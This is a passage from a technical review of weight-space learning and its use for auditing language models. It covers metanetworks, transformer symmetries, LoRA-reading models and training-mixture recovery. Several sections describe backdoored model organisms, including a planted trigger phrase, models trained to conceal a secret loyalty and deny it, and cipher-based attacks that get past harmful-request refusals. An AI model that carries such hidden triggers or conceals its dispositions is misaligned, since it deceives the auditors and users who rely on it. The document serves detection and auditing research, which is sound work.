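# Scaling weight-space learning to large models and its prospects for auditing

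## What it means to learn from a network's weights, and what an audit asks

Weight-space learning is a branch of machine learning in which one neural network takes the weights of another as its input and predicts something about that other network. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a network learns in training. The weights and the architecture (the number of neurons and how they connect) together determine what the network computes. A small image classifier may have a few thousand weights, while the language model Llama-3.3-70B has about 70 billion.

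A model's weights determine what it will do on any input, including things its developers never saw in testing. This makes weights attractive to an auditor, who must judge a model before other people rely on it. Nobody can inspect billions of numbers by eye, so weight-space learning trains a second network to analyse them. Researchers developed the method on thousands of small networks. It is still unclear whether it can work on large language models, and work well enough to expose hidden behaviour or tampering. Tampering here means an undisclosed change to a model's weights after a trusted version existed, or a hidden function planted in training.

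### From weights to a prediction

The second network is a metanetwork, a neural network that takes other networks' weights as input. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) uses this term. Training a metanetwork is much like training an image classifier, except that each example is a whole trained network. Researchers first train many networks and record the property of interest for each, such as its accuracy on test images. They then convert each network's weights into a form the metanetwork accepts, which in the simplest case is one long list of numbers. The metanetwork predicts the property, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the recorded value and adjusts the metanetwork's weights, leaving the input network unchanged. If this goes well, the finished metanetwork can predict the property for a network outside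 its training set without running that network on any images.

Two groups tried this in early 2020. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, and used off-the-shelf regression methods to predict their accuracy. On classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the full list of weights gave an R² of 0.970. (An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.) A summary of only 56 numbers did better, at 0.984. It consisted of the mean, variance and five percentiles of each layer's connection weights and, separately, of its biases (the constants that neurons add). The best predictor was a collection of decision trees, although a neural network came close.

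*Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) instead studied how networks had been trained. Its classifiers used the weights of 16,000 networks to predict each network's training dataset, optimisation method and other settings. A short run of consecutive weights, picked at random, often revealed a good deal about these settings.

The 56 summary numbers gave better predictions than the full list of weights, even though the list contains everything in the summary. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest this is because the summary has fewer inputs and because their predictors would struggle to sort thousands of values to find percentiles. The summary also stays the same whatever order the neurons come in, which turned out to matter a great deal for later work.

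### Why the order of neurons matters

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight and passes on the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The output is the sum of the two hidden values, each multiplied by its neuron's outgoing weight. Neuron A has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3, and neuron B has incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 5. For an input of 1, A passes on 2 and B passes on 0, so the output is 3 × 2 = 6. For an input of −2, A passes on 0 and B passes on 2, so the output is 5 × 2 = 10. Listed with the incoming weights first, the network's weights are (2, −1, 3, 5).

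Putting B before A changes the list to (−1, 2, 5, 3). Every position now holds a different number, but the outputs are still 6 and 10. The outputs also stay the same for every other input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged, like this one, is called a weight symmetry.

Reordering a network's hidden neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change the function it computes. A network with one hidden layer can be written as f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ hold the hidden neurons' incoming and outgoing weights and σ applies the same function to each neuron separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ gives W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x). Because σ treats every neuron alike, P can move outside it, and PᵀP cancels, which leaves the original function. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues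 (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, trace the observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990).

This is a serious problem for a metanetwork that treats the weights as a plain list, because the distance between two lists is a poor guide to how much their functions differ. The two lists above are about 5.1 apart in straight-line distance, although they compute the same function. Changing only the last weight of the original list from 5 to 4 moves it by a distance of 1, but lowers the output for −2 from 10 to 8. The number of equivalent lists also grows very fast with layer size. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, so the classifiers in the 2020 accuracy study, with three layers of 16 filters each, have roughly 10⁴⁰ equivalent lists per network. Unless a metanetwork is designed to account for this, it has to use training examples and capacity to learn that all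 of these lists represent the same network. Lim and colleagues describe the resulting loss of performance as large.

Summary statistics avoid the problem, but they do not record which weights connect to which. Swapping the two incoming weights in the example, but not the outgoing ones, gives (−1, 2, 3, 5). Each layer still contains the same numbers, so every mean and percentile is unchanged, but an input of 1 now produces 10 instead of 6. Statistics may be good enough to rank image classifiers by accuracy, but an auditor looking for one altered behaviour could not rely on them.

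An auditor would want a metanetwork that takes account of how neurons are connected but ignores their order. Navon and colleagues derived every linear layer with this property for plain multilayer networks. Their design is equivariant, meaning that reordering the input network's neurons reorders the output in the same way. If the output is a single number, such as predicted accuracy, the design can be invariant, meaning that reordering leaves the number unchanged. However, each new architecture needs its own analysis and hand-made layers.

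Lim and colleagues avoided much of this problem with a graph metanetwork, which treats the input network as a graph with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. The two-neuron example becomes a graph with four nodes and four edges, and the edges carry the numbers 2, −1, 3 and 5. In each round, every node adds up messages from its neighbours, and every edge then updates its description from the nodes at its two ends. After several rounds, the metanetwork pools the edge descriptions into one fixed-length vector and makes its prediction from that. Swapping A and B only renames two nodes, which changes none of the sums. The same metanetwork can also process networks of different depths and widths. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have further symmetries in their attention layers, which require extra structure in the graph.

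### Model zoos

All of this depends on having many trained networks with known properties. A model zoo is a collection of such networks, usually small and made with a common recipe. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) published 27 zoos containing a total of 50,360 image classifiers, which range from about 2,500 to 11.3 million weights. They varied settings such as the learning rate and the random starting point, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after every pass through the training data.

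Two checkpoints from the same training run in a zoo are nearly identical, so if one is in the metanetwork's training set and the other is in its test set, the test score will overstate the method's performance. Schürholt and colleagues therefore kept all checkpoints from each run on the same side of the split. Unterthiner and colleagues went further and used only one random starting point for each combination of settings.

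The zoos have grown since, but not nearly as fast as the models people use. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) says most evaluations still use small networks, and adds four new zoos with models of up to 86 million weights. Llama-3.3-70B is about 800 times larger than the largest of these. Public repositories hold millions of checkpoints, but as *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out, the largest models are the rarest because they cost the most to train. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists scaling to large models among the field's open questions.

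### Looking at the change instead of the whole model

Many language models in use are fine-tuned versions of a base model, meaning that a developer trained an existing model further on new data. If the base model is available, an auditor can make the input much smaller by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and studying only the weight difference.

Suppose a base model contains a matrix with rows (10, 5, 1), (2, 9, 4) and (7, 3, 8), and fine-tuning changes them to (16, 5, 9), (5, 9, 8) and (13, 3, 16). The weight difference has rows (6, 0, 8), (3, 0, 4) and (6, 0, 8). It is the product of the column (2, 1, 2) and the row (3, 0, 4), so it can be stored as six numbers instead of nine.

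LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, forces the change to have this structure from the start. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the base matrix W₀ and train only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the new weights are W₀ + BA. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A; in the example it is 1. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while B and A for a rank-4 update have 98,304 in total. When Hu and colleagues applied rank-4 updates to two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

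The thin matrices also show what the update does. In the example, the row (3, 0, 4) measures how much of a certain pattern is in the input, and the update adds the column (2, 1, 2), multiplied by that score, to the output. An input of (1, 1, 1) scores 7, so the update adds (14, 7, 14). An input of (4, 0, −3) scores 12 − 12 = 0, so the fine-tuned matrix gives the same output as the base matrix.

However, LoRA brings back the earlier difficulty in a new form. Doubling the column and halving the row gives (4, 2, 4) and (1.5, 0, 2), which have the same product. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) note in *W2T* that a single update has infinitely many such factorisations, and they remove the ambiguity with a procedure that ends in a singular value decomposition (SVD). An SVD writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces ranked by strength, each with one input direction and one output direction of length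 1. This update has only one piece, with strength 15, input direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and output direction (⅔, ⅓, ⅔). Every factorisation of the update leads to the same values, except that both directions may change sign together.

The pieces can be informative in real models too. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) applies an SVD to a rank-64 update that reinforcement learning produced in Olmo-3-7B, a 7-billion-weight language model. The strongest output directions lined up with variants of the word "Okay" and line breaks, the opening cue that training had made more frequent.

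The weight difference covers only changes made after the base model was trained. If somebody planted a hidden function in the base model, subtracting the base weights hides it.

### Four questions an auditor may ask

"Auditing a model" can mean several things, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another.

**What was the model trained on?** A metanetwork can learn to answer this question from models whose training data are on record. The answer may be a set of proportions, a yes or no, or a sentence. *WARP* estimates the mix of text domains in a model's training data from its weights. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.046 per domain for the language model BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, where the shares add up to 1. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) aims for a yes or no answer on whether a particular dataset was used in pretraining. *LoRAcles* presents language models that take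 LoRA weights as input and answer questions about them in words. One of its training examples pairs a question about what a model learned with an answer about practical asthma advice.

Knowing a model's training data is not enough to know how the model behaves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a known attack to build nine models from training text that was all either harmless or encrypted. Someone checking that text might find nothing wrong, yet the trained models answer harmful requests written in cipher.

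**Has the model been changed?** An auditor with a trusted copy can answer this without machine learning, since a single non-zero entry in the weight difference proves a change. It is harder to detect a change without a trusted copy, or to find where a model known to have changed was altered. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, set up small-scale versions of both tasks, detecting whether a language model has been fine-tuned and identifying which weights were altered. Even a perfect answer would not be enough for the auditor to reach a verdict, because most fine-tuning is legitimate.

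**Does it hide a triggered behaviour?** A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, planted one that makes a model bring up American basketball when a message opens with "Your SEP code is 432". With a wrong code or none, the model responds like any other assistant. A tester who doesn't know the code could ask many questions without seeing the behaviour, but the weights responsible for it are present whether or not anyone types the code. A useful audit would identify the trigger or the behaviour, or at least reliably detect that a backdoor exists.

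The usual measure for an alarm is the AUROC, the chance that the alarm scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not reflect how rare backdoors are. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, an alarm that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags only 5% of clean ones will still raise more than 50 false alarms for each backdoored model it finds.

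**What is it disposed to do?** A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as flattering users or concealing information. It may have no trigger to look for, and a yes or no answer is not much help, so the auditor needs a description of the tendency that further tests can confirm. Researchers practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 of them, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to admit to it when asked directly. The line between dispositions and backdoors is not always sharp. Shenoy and colleagues class a model that introduces errors only when fixing spelling as backdoored, though that is a fairly ordinary situation. Tendencies that nobody planted are harder still to define.

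There are three main approaches to getting such answers from a large language model. Wolanowsky and colleagues propose scaling up metanetworks that respect the transformer's symmetries. *LoRAcles* feeds the fine-tuning change to a language model, which then answers questions about it in words. Goel and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues compute with the weights instead of reading them, by running the fine-tuned model with a small extra adapter trained to make it describe its own behaviour.

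## The case for metanetworks built on a transformer's symmetries

Supporters of this approach want to extend the graph metanetwork from small classifiers to complete language models. Their main argument is that a metanetwork that has to learn symmetries from examples has less data and capacity left for the auditor's question. Wolanowsky and colleagues point out that a transformer has more kinds of symmetry than a plain multilayer network, so there is more to learn. In their survey, Han and colleagues call accounting for symmetry "crucial" for most uses of weights.

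The metanetwork takes in the complete model, so the auditor doesn't need the base model for comparison. This helps in practice when third parties modify and re-release open models without good records, and even more when the base model itself is under suspicion. *On The Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) adds that models are becoming larger and more opaque, while evaluating them directly takes substantial resources. Maron also co-authored the survey, the transformer work and the original graph metanetwork work, so much of this case comes from one circle of researchers.

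### The symmetries, one by one

A transformer language model works on text split into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. An embedding matrix gives each token a vector of d numbers, known as features. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each of which adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities for the next token.

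As in small networks, the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer can come in any order, and each block has its own ordering.

The features of the residual stream can also come in any order, but the same reordering must apply to the embedding, the unembedding and every layer in between, because every block reads the same vector and adds to it. A model with 32 blocks therefore has 32 independent orderings of feed-forward neurons but only one of residual features.

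An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. The layer adds up their outputs, so the order of the heads doesn't affect the result.

Inside each head there is a symmetry of a different kind. The head computes a query and a key for every token, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much attention the first pays to the second. Let X be a matrix with one row per token, and let W_q and W_k be the head's query and key matrices, each with d rows and d_k columns, where d_k is the head size. Apart from a constant, the attention scores are

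XW_q(XW_k)ᵀ = XW_qW_kᵀXᵀ.

Now take any invertible square matrix G with d_k rows. Replace W_q with W_qG, and W_k with W_k(G⁻¹)ᵀ. The product in the middle becomes

W_qG(W_k(G⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_qGG⁻¹W_kᵀ = W_qW_kᵀ.

G cancels, so every attention score is unchanged. Suppose the head size is 2, one token has the query (1, 2) and another has the key (1, 1). Their score is 1 + 2 = 3. If G has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (1, 3) and the key becomes (0, 1), so the score is still 0 + 3 = 3. Since G can be any invertible matrix, each head has a continuous, infinite range of equivalent settings, whereas a layer of neurons has only a finite number of orderings.

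The head's value and output matrices have the same kind of symmetry. The value matrix W_v extracts information from each token, and the output matrix W_o writes the result back to the residual stream. Only the product W_vW_o affects the output, so W_v can be multiplied by a second invertible matrix, and W_o by its inverse, without changing the output. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that a plain attention layer has no symmetries beyond these two and the reordering of heads, given conditions that randomly initialised networks normally meet.

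The last symmetry on Wolanowsky and colleagues' list involves the vocabulary. Reordering the rows of the embedding and the columns of the unembedding in the same way gives a model that makes the same predictions with the tokens renumbered, so it computes "the same function" only in a weaker sense. If all the models use the same tokenizer, the auditor knows which row belongs to which token, and a metanetwork that treats the numbering as arbitrary cannot use that knowledge.

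### Building a graph with the same symmetries

Tran, Vo and colleagues derived special layers by hand for these symmetries, and their metanetwork accepts only one transformer architecture. Representing the transformer as a graph avoids that restriction, although a metanetwork that accepts a wider model won't necessarily be right about it. It is hard to draw a graph with exactly the right symmetries. *CrossGMN* (2026) points out that the graph's symmetries depend on how one draws and labels it, as well as on the network it represents.

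The original graph metanetwork represents attention incorrectly because its graph doesn't show which nodes belong to which head. The query, key and value matrices all lead to the same set of nodes. Suppose a layer has two heads of size 2, with nodes 1 and 2 in one head and nodes 3 and 4 in the other. Swapping nodes 2 and 3 leaves the graph unchanged, but in the transformer it moves one dimension of each head into the other, which changes the attention scores. The metanetwork therefore treats two different models as the same.

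Wolanowsky and colleagues propose two replacements, called Graph Metanetworks for Transformers (GMT). The exact version, GMT-GL, multiplies the query and key matrices together and puts the entries of the product, W_qW_kᵀ, on the graph's edges, rather than the entries of each matrix. It does the same with W_vW_o. The invertible matrices cancel in these products, so equivalent settings of the weights produce the same graph.

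Coupling edges and head nodes limit which nodes can be reordered independently. Coupling edges carry no weights and join nodes that have to move together. They link each residual feature to its counterpart in the next layer, so that the features cannot be reordered in one block but not in another. They also link each token's embedding node to its unembedding node. Head nodes are used within attention, where GMT-GL gives every head its own copy of the d residual features. Without a further constraint, feature 7 of one head could swap with feature 7 of another while everything else stayed in place. Each head therefore has one extra node, joined to all its features, that forces them to move as a group.

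The version that needs less compute, GMT-P, gives each of the four attention matrices its own edges, so every weight corresponds to one edge. It respects reorderings within a head but not the continuous changes. The edges within each head already connect its nodes, so GMT-P doesn't need head nodes.

A theorem shows that two models give matching graphs if and only if one of the listed symmetries turns one model into the other. For GMT-P, the list contains only the reorderings. The theorem guarantees first that the metanetwork gives the same answer for equivalent models, and second that the graph loses no information except which of the equivalent models it came from. For GMT-GL, the second guarantee requires each head's matrices to have full rank. If W_q contained only zeros, for instance, the product would be zero whatever was in W_k, so W_k could not be recovered from the graph. This does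 little harm, since W_k would then have no effect on the model.

The theorem covers the graphs, not the network that processes them. A message-passing network can fail to distinguish two different graphs, and a difference between graphs may be too subtle to learn from the available examples. In the experiments, the network runs three rounds of message passing, so each node's description reflects only weights within three edges. Only the final pooling combines information from distant layers. This may be enough to detect properties that leave traces throughout the weights, such as the choice of training data, but a hidden function that depends on a chain of weights across many layers looks harder to detect.

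Exactness also requires more edges in large models. For a model of width d, the product W_qW_kᵀ has d² entries, while the two matrices it replaces have 2 × d × d_k together. With a width of 4,096 and a head size of 128, that is 16,777,216 entries instead of 1,048,576, or 16 times as many. A layer with 32 such heads would need about 1.07 billion edges for 67 million attention weights. The models in the experiments have at most four heads, so using the product at most doubles the number of entries. Even so, Wolanowsky and colleagues had to limit GMT-GL to 130 passes through their larger dataset, compared with 400 for the other methods. GMT-P avoids the expansion, but it still needs one edge per weight, which takes a lot of memory. Hierarchical designs are meant to reduce this.

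### Current language models have different symmetries

The formal analysis covers a transformer without an encoding of word order. Most current models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation matrix R, which depends on the distance between the tokens, between W_q and W_kᵀ, so G cancels only if it commutes with R. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this condition rules out most of the query-key symmetries.

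In the earlier example, suppose the distance between the two tokens corresponds to a quarter turn. The query (1, 2) becomes (2, −1) and scores 1 against the key (1, 1), but the altered query (1, 3) becomes (3, −1) and scores −1 against the altered key (0, 1). Even exchanging the two dimensions changes the score, since the query (2, 1) becomes (1, −2) and scores −1 against the key (1, 1).

Rotary encoding reduces the query-key symmetry to a separate rotation and rescaling for each pair of dimensions. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), this leaves as many free numbers as the head has dimensions, or 128 instead of 16,384 for a head size of 128. In many models, several query heads also share one key head, so they must be transformed together. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the value-output symmetry, which doesn't depend on position.

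A metanetwork that misses a symmetry has to learn it from examples, which is inefficient, but assuming a false symmetry is worse because the metanetwork then cannot distinguish some models that behave differently. GMT would have this problem with rotary models. If GMT-GL were applied unchanged, it would record W_qW_kᵀ and lose the information about how attention varies with distance. GMT-P would wrongly treat the query-key dimensions as interchangeable. Numbering those dimensions within each head to distinguish them should fix GMT-P. GMT-GL has no equally simple fix, because a single product no longer determines the attention scores.

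Wolanowsky and colleagues acknowledge that their list of symmetries is incomplete and omits, for example, rescalings of the normalisation layers. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes another symmetry in the feed-forward layers of Llama-style models, where multiplying one set of a hidden unit's incoming weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the model's output unchanged. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds that in models with RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, the features of the residual stream can change sign as well as order without affecting the output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that the whole stream can be rotated in any way once the normalisation layers' scale factors have been moved into the neighbouring matrices.

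It also isn't obvious that a metanetwork should ignore every true symmetry. In a 2025 workshop paper listed by the Munich research centre MCML, Kiwitt, Tahmasebi and Jegelka argue that the answer depends on what one wants to predict, and that removing some symmetries can leave a metanetwork unable to represent certain targets. This seems relevant to auditing, because two models that compute the same function can have different histories, including whether somebody fine-tuned them.

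### Three experiments on small language models

Wolanowsky and colleagues tested their graphs on two new collections of character-level language models. They compared the graphs with the original graph metanetwork and with three methods that ignore the transformer's structure. These three are a plain network that takes the weights as a long list, the same network trained on randomly transformed, equivalent copies of each model, and DeepSets, which treats the weights as an unordered collection.

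In the first task, the metanetwork had to predict the proportions of Shakespeare, simple children's stories and Wikipedia in a model's training text. The researchers trained 3,000 models, each with about 90,000 to 150,000 weights. They mixed the three sources in random proportions for each model but kept the total amount of text the same.

The second task used 4,000 models with 3.8 to 5.1 million weights each, all trained on Shakespeare. Half were then fine-tuned on Wikipedia with LoRA, and each update was merged into the model's weights, so no separate adapter remained. The metanetwork had to identify the fine-tuned models without access to their original weights.

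The third task again used the fine-tuned models and required classifying each weight as changed or unchanged. GMT-GL could not perform this task because its edges carry products instead of individual weights.

| Method | Training mixture: average error per corpus (lower is better) | Fine-tuned or not: AUROC | Which weights changed: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.195 | 0.624 | 0.561 |
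| Plain network with transformed copies | 0.199 | 0.589 | 0.780 |
| DeepSets | 0.197 | 0.578 | 0.550 |
| Original graph metanetwork | 0.144 | 0.936 | 0.974 |
| GMT-P | 0.121 | 0.950 | 0.993 |
| GMT-GL | 0.119 | 0.956 | – |

On the mixture task, always answering "one third each" would give an error of about 0.198. The three methods without graphs therefore learned next to nothing from the training models, and training the plain network on equivalent copies of those models didn't help. GMT's error was about 40% lower than the constant answer's, and the original graph's was 27% lower. When Wolanowsky and colleagues varied the number of training models, GMT did better than the original graph every time. This is the best support so far for the claim that building in symmetry reduces the number of training examples needed.

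It is less clear which symmetries matter. GMT-GL and GMT-P differ by 0.002 on the mixture task, well within the variation between repeated runs, so the continuous symmetries, the most striking addition in theory, made almost no difference here. A metanetwork from Tran, Vo and colleagues that respects these symmetries had an error of 0.210 on a subset of 500 models with identical architecture, against about 0.165 for both versions of GMT. However, the version of their metanetwork tested was very small, with a single symmetry-respecting layer. Most of the benefit seems to come from representing the transformer as a graph, and a smaller part from handling the heads and the residual stream correctly. That is encouraging for using the version of GMT that needs less computation on large models.

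Part of the advantage could also have come from the embedding, which the original graph leaves out. Wolanowsky and colleagues checked this by removing the embedding and unembedding from every method's input. GMT still did clearly better, though all the methods got worse, so these matrices hold some of the evidence about training data.

In the fine-tuning test, GMT-GL classified 86% of models correctly and the original graph 84%. The researchers report no repeated runs for this task, so such a small gap may be partly luck. More notably, all the graph methods could detect fine-tuning without a base model for comparison.

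However, the fine-tuned models in this test were all made with much the same recipe. Each received a rank-4 LoRA update with the same scaling factor, optimiser and learning rate, using text from Wikipedia. Only the number of passes through the text and the choice of matrices to update varied. A metanetwork could therefore score well by recognising traces of this recipe, and the results don't show whether it would detect a higher-rank update or ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. The negative examples are simple too, as each had one round of training on one small corpus. Commercial language models go through several stages of training before release, so the line between "base" and "fine-tuned" is partly a matter of convention.

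The results on locating changed weights also need care. LoRA alters a matrix as a whole, so the metanetwork is in effect choosing among the 24 matrices in each model that might have changed, not finding individual weights. The comparison with the plain network is also uneven. Its accuracy of 76% and its macro-F1, a score that counts both classes equally, are what one would get by always answering "unchanged" when 76% of weights are unchanged, and its AUROC of 0.561 is only a little better than guessing. The graph methods' accuracy and macro-F1 are arithmetically impossible with that share and imply a roughly even split, so the two groups of methods must have been tested on different mixes of weights. The comparison between graphs is sounder, and there accuracy rose from 90.4% with the original graph to 95.2% with GMT-P, which halves the errors.

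Wolanowsky and colleagues did not try two useful baselines. One is the layer-by-layer summary statistics that worked so well on image classifiers in 2020, and the other is the singular values of each matrix, in which a rank-4 update might well stand out. Without these comparisons, it is hard to know how much of the detection result depends on using a graph.

### Recovering training mixtures with gradients

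*WARP* addresses the mixture question on models roughly a thousand times larger, without modelling symmetries. In the classification used in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, *WARP* belongs with methods that work from derived quantities such as gradients. These methods need suitable data and can miss whatever that data doesn't reveal.

The method requires the base model, the fine-tuned model, and example texts from every domain that the training data may have included. It creates 15 intermediate models by blending the two sets of weights in different proportions. For each example text, it computes the gradient on each intermediate model, which gives the small weight change that would most improve that model on the text. If this change points towards the fine-tuned model, the text resembles the training data. The method scores how closely the two directions match and averages the scores by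 domain, giving a table with one row per domain and one column per intermediate model. A simple formula or a small trained network converts the table into an estimate of each domain's share of the training data.

Symmetries cause little trouble because the two models share a history, so their neurons are normally in the same order. Reordering the neurons of both models in the same way also rearranges the gradient and the direction of change to match, so the score doesn't change. Reordering only the fine-tuned model's neurons would ruin the comparison, since most of the weight difference would be meaningless. A developer could do this on purpose without affecting the model's behaviour. GMT's output would be the same before and after the reordering, which is an advantage of building in the symmetry.

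Huang, Goyal and colleagues, who developed *WARP*, tested it on BERT and GPT-2 with four text datasets. The "domains" were the classes within each dataset, such as news topics or the star ratings of reviews, rather than broad sources like web text and code. They fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures per dataset, using 32 at a time to train the small network and 8 to test it. The network's average error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for always guessing equal shares. The BERT result is impressive given so few training models, but the GPT-2 result is modest.

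Membership inference, a simpler method, sometimes comes close to *WARP*. It checks whether fine-tuning lowered the model's error on each text and counts the positive results in each domain. It needs no trained network and had an average error of 0.063 on BERT and 0.141 on GPT-2. It beat the best version of *WARP* in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. On BERT, it also beat the version of *WARP* that uses the simple formula, which had an error of 0.086, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that this version outperforms all the baselines.

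Huang, Goyal and colleagues leave large language models for future work. These models usually go through several rounds of further training with different objectives and dozens of domains, so a straight line between the first and last weights may be a poor substitute for the path training took.

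## The case for language models that read fine-tuning changes

Supporters of this approach read only the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base, rather than the complete model. This is practical because few organisations can afford to train a large language model from scratch, and most models in use descend from a handful of bases. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) calls this arrangement "train-once, audit-many", because an auditor trains one reader for a base model and can then apply it to every model fine-tuned from that base. The paper is about adapters that make a fine-tuned model describe itself, but the argument applies equally to a separate language model that takes the weight difference as input.

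Without a base model to subtract, a language model has to read all of a network's weights, and the input soon becomes too large as networks grow. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of networks with only about 2,000 weights each. They expect feeding in whole matrices to become impractical beyond a few million weights. A LoRA is a much shorter input than the full weights, and an SVD can compress it further.

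As with *WARP*, symmetries cause little trouble as long as the fine-tuned model keeps its base's ordering of neurons. If the reader is built on the same base, a direction in the weight difference corresponds to features that the reader already uses. However, each base model needs its own reader. Deliberately reordering the neurons would also defeat the reader, although the enormous weight difference would reveal the reordering.

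An auditor can also ask a language model any question in words and treat its answer as a hypothesis to test. A metanetwork that outputs training proportions, by contrast, needs new labels and new training before it can detect a secret loyalty.

Sometimes an auditor may have little to examine besides the weight changes themselves. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers convert written instructions for AI agents into LoRAs to save space in the prompt. Anyone can read the instructions before trusting them, but a LoRA is a block of numbers that people can't read directly. Boëlle and colleagues add that language models are starting to edit weights directly, which leaves no training data to inspect.

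### From a LoRA to an answer

The main example is *LoRAcles*, which De Schamphelaere, Bauer, Nanda and Ong presented at a 2026 ICML workshop. The project also publishes model cards, the notes that accompany released models. These cards document the method in detail, but they describe versions in development, so their scores are not the paper's results. The card *LoRAcle* covers a version built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a language model with 30 billion weights and 48 layers.

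To make training examples, the developers trained about 13,400 LoRAs of rank 16, each for 16 steps on a small set of documents. A set might cover a single subject, such as road repairs, but many mix unrelated subjects. Each LoRA comes with a question about what it learned and an answer based on its documents. *LoRAcles* calls this self-supervised because the documents provide the correct answers and nobody has to invent and verify thousands of hidden behaviours.

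To compress each LoRA, the method applies an SVD to the change in each matrix and keeps one side of the result for seven matrices per layer. For the query, key, value and feed-forward gate and up matrices, it keeps the input directions, which describe what the change responds to in the residual stream. For the attention output and feed-forward down matrices, it keeps the output directions, which describe what the change writes back. Every direction therefore has 2,048 numbers, the width of the residual stream. The method multiplies each direction by its strength to produce a direction token, which the reader model receives in place of a word.

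With the 16 strongest directions for each side, the count is

16 ranks × 48 layers × 7 matrix sides = 5,376 direction tokens.

That makes about 11 million numbers, or roughly one for every 2,700 weights in the model. The equivalent token count for Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, is 16 × 40 × 7 = 4,480.

The compression discards one direction from each pair. The small update in the first section had strength 15 and input direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If it belonged to a query matrix, its token would be 15 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (9, 0, 12), which omits the output direction.

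The feed-forward layers lose more information. Each has 128 alternative sets of weights, called experts, and the model uses eight of them per token. The LoRA changes all 128 experts in up to 16 directions each, or up to 2,048 directions per matrix side. The method ranks these directions jointly and keeps 16. Averaging the experts first would lose even more, because their changes largely cancel, leaving a signal about 100 times weaker.

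**Injecting the tokens.** The prompt contains 5,376 question marks as placeholders, in 16 groups labelled by rank. The frozen language model processes them normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, the code then adds a direction token v to the model's own vector h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Suppose h is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. The token (9, 0, 12) has length 15, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0, 0.8) again, and the result is (2, 1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3.8, 1, 4.4).

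The injection removes the strength that the SVD measured and keeps only the rank order, so a token ten times as strong would give the same result. The sign is also arbitrary. The SVD could also return (−0.6, 0, −0.8), which would turn h into (0.2, 1, −0.4), so the reader has to learn that a vector and its negative can represent the same change.

Training the reader leaves the language model's own weights frozen. A new adapter with about 214 million weights learns to predict the answer to a question, word by word, from the question and the tokens. One pass through the examples requires a single GPU. The fine-tuned model never runs, in training or in an audit.

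The auditor can use the same procedure on a model whose weights were all fine-tuned. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights, approximates the change in each matrix with 16 directions, and continues as before. *LoRAcles* reports that its reader models can describe some behaviours learned through this kind of fine-tuning.

### Swapping the tokens

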